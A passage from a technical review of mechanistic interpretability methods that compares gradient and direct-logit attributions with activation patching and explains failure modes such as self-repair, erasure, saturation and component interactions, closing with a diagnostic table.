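For heads and neurons, one of the simplest baselines, ranking them by the size of their activations, sometimes outscored Layer-wise Target Propagation. On the IOI task, ranking heads this way scored 92.9 against 86.9 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82.5 against 54.9 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but it scored lower than Layer-wise Target Propagation on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On factual statements, Layer-wise Target Propagation scored higher on all four models.

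Jantsch and colleagues point out that their method finds the important components sooner. With only a few components restored, the probability of the right name rose above 140% of its original value. Restoring components that work against the right name then lowered the probability, which reduced the area under the curve. They attribute this partly to using a single logit as the target, which misses components that help by suppressing the competing name.

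Both explanations are reasonable, but activation size does not indicate which name is right. If this baseline can win a test, the test may reward keeping the largest heads more than finding those that support the answer.

### Direct contributions compared with real effects

The lowest correlations come from reward models, which give each response a single quality score that developers use to train language models. Direct logit attribution is easy to apply to these models because a fixed vector turns the final residual stream into the score, so we can project each component's output onto that vector.

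Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these direct contributions with patching in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Each has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLPs. For one pair of responses per quality, Nadaf replaced each block's output on the preferred response with its output on the other response. The rank correlations between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects were:

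- in Skywork-Reward, −0.45 for helpfulness, −0.26 for correctness and −0.07 for safety
- in ArmoRM, −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 for the same qualities.

Contributions and patching effects ranked the components very differently. For helpfulness in Skywork-Reward, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention block, at 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. Each figure comes from a single pair, so the exact values mean little.

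Much of this mismatch comes from how the two were compared. The contributions are direct effects at the last token, whereas the patches replaced a block's output at every token and let all later blocks recompute. The first MLP's output depends on little more than the words themselves, so replacing it at every token is close to swapping the whole response, and direct attribution isn't meant to predict the effect of that.

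Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss of a late MLP. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later block can compensate for it. The last MLP may write much the same vector for both responses, so that exchanging its outputs changes little. If so, the contributions should have been measured relative to the other response, as the patches were. Nadaf also found the last MLP among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three qualities in both models, so a high contribution from it is weak evidence about a particular response.

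Direct logit attribution can be inaccurate even as an estimate of direct effects. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested it for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. They subtracted a head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed only the final normalisation, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. The attribution's average error was 49% of the average effect.

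Only the change in the final $\sigma$ can cause this error. The error equals the logit that remains after the removal times the relative change in $\sigma$. If removing a head lowers $\sigma$ by 0.5%, the error is 0.1 for a remaining logit of 20, but less than 0.02 for a remaining logit difference of 3.5. Baroni and colleagues used single logits, so the error may be much smaller for the logit differences that most analyses use.

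| Study | Model and pieces | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (RelP) | GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | Total | Total | Correlation 0.956 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (RelP) | Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | Total | Total | Correlation 0.622 |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,024 heads | Total | Total | Correlation 0.80, rank correlation 0.39 |
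| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features, 20 prompts | Total, without sign | Total | Rank correlation 0.72 |
| Nadaf | Two reward models, 64 blocks each | Direct | Total | Rank correlation −0.45 to 0.13 |
| Baroni and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, all heads | Direct | Direct | Average error 49% |

The studies' sample sizes also ranged from 1,000 texts for the heads of GPT-2 Small to a single pair of responses for each of Nadaf's figures. Attributions are usually used on single sentences, but a good average match doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any one of them, because averaging over prompts cancels errors that vary between prompts.

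### Is LayerNorm to blame?

Neel Nanda suspected that LayerNorm causes many of attribution patching's errors, because the gradient assigns zero effect to a change along the direction of LayerNorm's input vector. The problem should be worst when a patch replaces the whole residual stream at a position. RelP freezes LayerNorm's denominator, $\sigma$, and its correlation with activation patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small is 0.968, compared with 0.753 for attribution patching. Freezing $\sigma$ is a plausible explanation for the improvement.

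Baroni and colleagues tested Nanda's idea by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant close to its average in one normalisation after another, and fine-tuned the model until it recovered. Replacing every $\sigma$ at once ruined the model. The gradual method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

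The final normalisation is linear in the retrained models, so direct logit attribution gives the direct effects exactly and its error falls from 49% to zero. This change doesn't make direct contributions any better at predicting total effects.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream before each block on 480 IOI prompts and summed the absolute errors over token positions. Their control was a copy of the model fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm in place. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 higher without LayerNorm, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082.

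This is good evidence that LayerNorm isn't the main cause of the errors in the residual stream. If it isn't, RelP's improvement must come from something else. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in these tests, and GPT-2 has no gated layers. The only other nonlinear part they changed was GELU, where they used the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. The ratio can be much more accurate for large changes, so GELU is a plausible cause of the errors.

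The two results may still be compatible with a larger role for LayerNorm, because retraining GPT-2 without it also changed the rest of the network. The vector at the first token is normally far longer than the others, but not in the retrained models. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to that token fell from 55% to 45%. Other nonlinear parts may have become harder to approximate at the same time.

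The measurements also differ. Baroni and colleagues measured absolute errors, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured correlations, and one can improve without the other. Baroni and colleagues also tested only the residual stream, whereas RelP's largest gains are for MLP outputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their rules only in combination. A direct test would run RelP on the original GPT-2 Small with only $\sigma$ frozen, then with only the GELU ratio, and then with both. It would also apply the GELU ratio to the model without LayerNorm. If the ratio alone produced most of the improvement in both models, LayerNorm would not be the main source of the error.

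LayerNorm matters for a few components. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium has neurons that change all the logits by nearly the same amount, so they contribute almost nothing to any logit difference, but they regulate the model's confidence by changing LayerNorm's $\sigma$. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons with its average, the loss rose in the original model and stayed the same in the model without LayerNorm. A decomposition that freezes $\sigma$ attributes almost none of this effect to the neurons.

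### Benchmark results from 2026

The leading method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns one score per component by gradient descent instead of linearising the network. At each training step, it chooses a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and patches the rest with values from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. At the time of the paper, the method's circuit performance ratio on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

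A value of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the selected circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. The method is therefore very good at finding components that help, but the score doesn't measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing each one. Arora and colleagues criticise this measure because it has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. On another measure they tried, which rewards small circuits for preferring the right answer, integrated gradients came close to the learned scores and beat them for some types of component.

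Their comparison of rankings fits the results for RelP. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned scores for MLPs, but not for attention heads. Rankings from AttnLRP, whose rules for normalisation and gates resemble RelP's, mostly matched the learned scores, as did those from patching each component separately. This independently supports the finding that ordinary gradients are least reliable for MLPs. The comparison doesn't replicate RelP's correlations with patching, which used different prompts and a different measure.

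### Are the circuits specific to their task?

A method can predict patching effects well and still select components that matter for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested RelP for this on six tasks and five models. A task's circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 5.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. RelP did better than integrated gradients, for which the difference was 0.7 points, but most of the damage still wasn't specific to the task.

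The result is consistent with RelP's high correlations. A high RelP score means that a component carries information that differs between two prompts, such as which name occurs twice. Removing the component also removes everything else it does, and other tasks depend on much of what an MLP does. Li and Subramani set the outputs to zero in their main experiments but reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

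Building the circuits from single MLP neurons instead raised the gap to 26.8 points. These circuits are specific but inconsistent, because different examples of the same task use mostly different neurons. The neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only 4.5% of the circuit for an individual example, compared with 78.4% for heads and MLPs. An attribution to neurons may therefore describe one prompt well without describing how the model performs the task in general.

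IOI was the exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that models perform this task mainly with attention heads. RelP and Layer-wise Target Propagation both got their best correlations on IOI, but accurate scores there don't guarantee accurate scores on tasks that depend more on MLP neurons.

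## Recognising when a linearisation misleads

Several failures can produce the same low correlation between predicted and measured effects, so the correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The remedy for one failure often doesn't help with another.

### Compensation by later components

Suppose one component writes $a$ and a later one acts as its backup, so that the output is

$$y = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9 - a)$$

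At $a = 1$ the backup is off and the output is 1. The frozen rule and the gradient both give the first component the full credit of 1. But if we remove that component, the backup switches on and the output falls only to 0.9.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect, which in this example is −0.1 − (−1) = 0.9. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. The amount varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. McGrath and colleagues had found more regular compensation when they ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts. At layer 23 of 32, it explained 92% of the variance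 in how the later layers' direct effects changed.

Self-repair has at least three sources, the simplest of which is normalisation. Removing a head often shrinks the final $\sigma$, which enlarges the logits that remain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. We can test for it by repeating the ablation with $\sigma$ frozen or with a logit difference as the target.

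Another source is a later component that was already opposing the first one. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that reads this and adds $-0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Direct logit attribution predicts a fall of $x$, while a backward pass predicts the correct $0.3x$ because it includes the route through the later component. But a backward pass can't predict the effect of the ReLU backup, which has a gradient of zero until it switches on.

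Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly opposition of this kind. They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons step by step from their values on one statement to those on the other, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at every step.

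The contributions changed along nearly straight lines. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of a unit's range. A unit that stayed at rest until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead. Of the 81 units, 52 reliably contributed more as the original signal weakened, and 16 contributed less. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the experiment covers one task and the units were selected for writing words related to truth and falsehood.

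On IOI, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same pattern, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened. A head can do this without having opposed the right name at first. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers at +0.57 before removing the Name Movers and +1.68 afterwards, so the backups were already helping before the removal.

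Some backups, the third source of self-repair, may be completely inactive until something fails. Gong and colleagues proved that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. In the example at the start, the backup outputs 0, has a gradient of 0 and makes no difference when removed, as would be true of a neuron that never switches on.

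Removing the main component first makes a backup easier to find. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head with the Name Movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the unmodified model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Outside IOI, the ranking is much less reliable. It agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

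We can confirm that a suspected backup does the repairing by removing the main component while holding the backup at its original output. Removing the Name Movers alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues also held the eight backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

### Whether to believe the attribution or the ablation

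Rushing and Nanda write that it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component is. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the layer that acted in the original run or the parts that take over after an ablation. They suggest borrowing from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular outcome.

One definition in that theory lets us hold other parts at their actual values. In the ReLU example, the backup's actual value was 0. If we hold it there and remove the first component, the output falls from 1 to 0, which agrees with the attribution.

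The attribution therefore better describes what the component did on this run, where it supplied the whole output and the backup supplied nothing, while the ablation better predicts what would happen if someone deleted the component. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs the ablation result, and the attribution would badly mislead them. It makes sense to report both, along with the effect of removing the component while the backup stays frozen.

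This defence of attribution doesn't apply to every large credit. When a later component cancels 70% of what an earlier one wrote, a direct credit of 100% describes even the original run poorly.

### Erasure and cancellation

Changing one line of McGrath and colleagues' toy network, so that the second component always writes $-x$, turns self-repair into erasure. With an input of 3, the first component writes 3, the second writes −3, and the output is 0. Removing the first component has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero, as in the self-repair version. The credits on the original run distinguish the two cases, because they are 3 and −3 for erasure but 3 and 0 for self-repair.

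Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $x$ with the projection ratio

$$\frac{x\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2, six of the eight of which wrote in the opposite direction.

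A low ratio alone doesn't prove that these heads were responding to head 2's output, since they might write the same vector whatever head 2 wrote. Janiak and colleagues therefore removed head 2's output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on what head 2 wrote.

Direct logit attribution gave the head and its erasers large credits of opposite sign, with a correlation of −0.70 across ordinary text. It also credited the head with helping to predict "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, this credit hardly changed, so it did not come from the content of the prompt. The credits of four other heads changed a great deal under the same test.

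That study covers one head in a very small model, but a related pattern is common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Vectors from layers further apart did not.

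Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output and measured how the next layer responded. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was shrunk, and the relationship was nearly linear. An analysis of the next layer's derivatives showed that it cancels some directions almost completely and amplifies others by about half.

GPT-2 and the Phi models don't have this pattern, so direct credits may be more misleading for a middle layer of Llama than tests on GPT-2 suggest.

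When later components erase what an earlier one wrote, the best remedy is to compute credit with a backward pass, or to treat the writer and its erasers as one component. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt, measuring its contribution relative to a second prompt also removes the false credit. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching.

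Backward-pass credits can also be unreliable when a component's effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the target by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4.9 through another. Its total credit is 0.1, but a 10% error in either route would be about 0.5, five times the total credit. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching, identifies this cancellation as one of two main reasons why the method misses important components. It proposes applying dropout to the backward pass, which blocks some of the routes so that they no longer cancel.

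### Saturation

The other reason *AtP* gives is saturated attention. In the earlier example of a head with scores of 6 and 0, the gradient predicted that setting the first score to zero would cause a fall of 0.03, but the actual fall was 1.00. The symptom is a component that receives almost no credit but has a large patching effect.

For queries and keys, the study recommends recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched values and using the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, this recovers the full drop of 1.00 in the head's output. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require running the later layers.

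Activation functions saturate too. Suppose a GELU neuron has an input of −4 on one prompt, where its output and slope are both close to zero. If a patch from a second prompt raises the input to 2, the output rises by 1.95, but the tangent and the frozen ratio both predict almost no change. For the reverse patch, the tangent predicts a fall of 6.5 and the ratio predicts 5.9, while the actual fall is 1.95. Comparing credits computed on the two prompts is a quick way to check for saturation. When they disagree this much, neither is reliable, and it is better to patch the component directly or use integrated gradients.

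A similar symptom can occur when two attended positions carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this attention self-repair. Suppose a head has scores of 6, 6 and 0 for three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only about 0.001, because attention moves to the other position. Setting both to zero lowers it by 0.33.

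Here the gradient for each score is correctly small, because changing either score alone has little effect, so recomputing the softmax for one patch at a time wouldn't help. The paper compares the problem to a firing squad in which either of two shots would have been fatal. Preventing only one shot wouldn't have saved the victim, so neither soldier seems to have made a difference. To address this, the paper raises the softmax temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the softmax and lets positions with different values affect the gradient. The researchers chose this rule of thumb by experiment. The direct test is to change both scores together.

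### Suppression and silence

A component can help the right answer by lowering the logit of a wrong one. If the right answer is "Mary" and a head lowers the logit of "John" by 2 without changing that of "Mary", the head's credit is 0 when the target is the logit of "Mary" and 2 when the target is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Ablating the head would likewise change the difference but not the logit of "Mary". We can find such heads by attributing the logits of several likely wrong answers as well as that of the right one.

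The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small are also easy to miss because, on most IOI prompts, they lower the logit of the correct name and so don't appear in a list of the largest positive contributions. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these heads suppress a token that the model is already predicting and that occurs earlier in the text. If earlier layers wrongly favoured "John" over "Mary", the heads would lower the logit of "John", and the logit of "Mary" alone would not show this.

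The two negative heads also contribute to the self-repair, because they have less to suppress when the Name Movers stop promoting "Mary". According to *Copy Suppression*, they account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The Name Movers' output affects the backup heads differently, by changing where those heads attend. A method with frozen attention would miss that effect even if it kept every negative term.

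Inactive features are harder to find, because they have no activation to decompose. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for familiar names switch them off, which allows the model to answer. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain only active features, so the graph for a question about a famous person has no "can't answer" features and no edges leading to them.

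Suppose such a feature receives +4 by default and −6 from a familiar-name feature, so its input is −2 and it stays off. When active, it lowers the answer's logit by 1 per unit of activation. Removing the familiar-name feature turns the silent feature on with an activation of 4, and the logit falls by 4. The graph predicts no fall through this route. We may therefore suspect a silent feature when removing an active feature lowers the answer's logit much more than the active feature's edges predict.

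The next step is to list the features that switch on after the removal, since Haiku's transcoder has far too many features for us to check every silent one. We can then attribute each listed feature's input on the original prompt, because that input is still a sum even when it is below the threshold. It is useful to compare this with a second prompt where the feature is active, such as a question about an unknown person.

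### Strong interactions

First-order terms give each component one number, so they predict that removing two components has the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between components 1 and 2 is the error in that prediction:

$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

where each $\delta$ is the fall in output after the removal. For the component and backup at the start of this section, the falls are 0.1 and 0 separately and 1 together, so the interaction is +0.9. For a product of 2 and 3, all three falls are 6 and the interaction is −6. A positive interaction suggests that the components can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that they depend on each other. In the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

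Groups of three or more components can interact in ways that tests of pairs don't detect. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ components needs $2^n$ interventions. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is about 67 million, compared with 325 for testing every pair.

An approach that takes less computation is to measure how one component interacts with a chosen set. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a component's ablation effect after removing the set equals the sum of its interactions with the set's members, individually and in combination. For a candidate backup and the three Name Movers, this combines seven interaction terms in a single comparison. The comparison can't separate the terms, and positive and negative ones may cancel, but it can indicate whether a first-order description is good enough for that component.

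### Finding where the prediction fails

We can find the size of change at which a linear prediction fails by making the change gradually. Let $a$ be the component's original output and $\tilde a$ its output on a second prompt. We replace $a$ with

$$a + t(\tilde a - a)$$

and raise $t$ from 0 to 1, running the rest of the model each time. The linear prediction is proportional to $t$. The prediction fails at the first $t$ where its error exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, and a few more runs around that point locate it more precisely.

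The table applies this to the backup example, where $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and to the saturated head, whose first score falls from 6 to 0. Both predictions use the gradient.

| Share of the full change | Backup, predicted fall | Backup, real fall | Softmax, predicted fall | Softmax, real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
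| 75% | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the prediction fails at 20% of the change for the backup and at just over half for the softmax. The curve's shape also helps identify the cause. A curve that matches the prediction at first and then goes flat suggests a backup, while one that starts flat and then becomes steep suggests saturation. If the real effects form a straight line with the wrong slope, the attribution probably leaves out indirect routes or uses a frozen multiplier where the gradient would be more accurate.

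Zero ablation can make a good linear prediction look bad by moving an activation outside the range where the prediction holds. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, these values become +1 and −1, and their midpoint, 2, becomes 0. An activation of zero is then −2 on this scale. The responses they measured were linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off further out.

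Nadaf's library for reward models measures how far a patched activation lies from normal ones, allowing for how much they usually vary in each direction, and flags distant patches that have large effects. If a prediction fails only on flagged patches, the intervention may be the cause.

A sweep tests only the components we choose. To check for components that a method has missed, *AtP* recommends setting aside the high-scoring ones and patching random subsets of the rest. If these patches have little effect, any missed effects are probably small. The check needs many different subsets because two components with opposite effects would cancel whenever both were in the same subset.

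| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation does much less than the backward-pass credit predicts | A backup switches on | Repeat with later components held at their original outputs, then remove the component and suspected backups together |
| The gap closes when the final $\sigma$ stays frozen | Renormalisation | Repeat with a logit difference as the target |
| Direct credit is large but the backward-pass credit and ablation effect are both small | Erasure or standing opposition | Track the projection ratio and remove the writer from the suspected eraser's input |
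| Credit stays the same when the component's input comes from unrelated text | A constant output | Measure contributions relative to a second prompt |
| Credit is near zero but patching has a large effect | Saturation, or routes that cancel | Compare credits from both prompts, recompute the softmax, and patch the routes separately |
| Ablation changes the logit difference but not the answer's logit | Suppression of a competitor | Attribute the competitor's logit |
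| Removing an active feature does more than its edges predict | It was keeping another feature off | List the features that switch on and attribute their inputs on the original prompt |
| Predictions are right for single components but wrong for groups | Interactions | Compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects |
| Predictions are right for small changes but wrong for large ones | The change leaves the linear range or the normal range of activations | Raise $t$ from 0 to 1, find where the error exceeds the tolerance, and check how unusual the activations are there |
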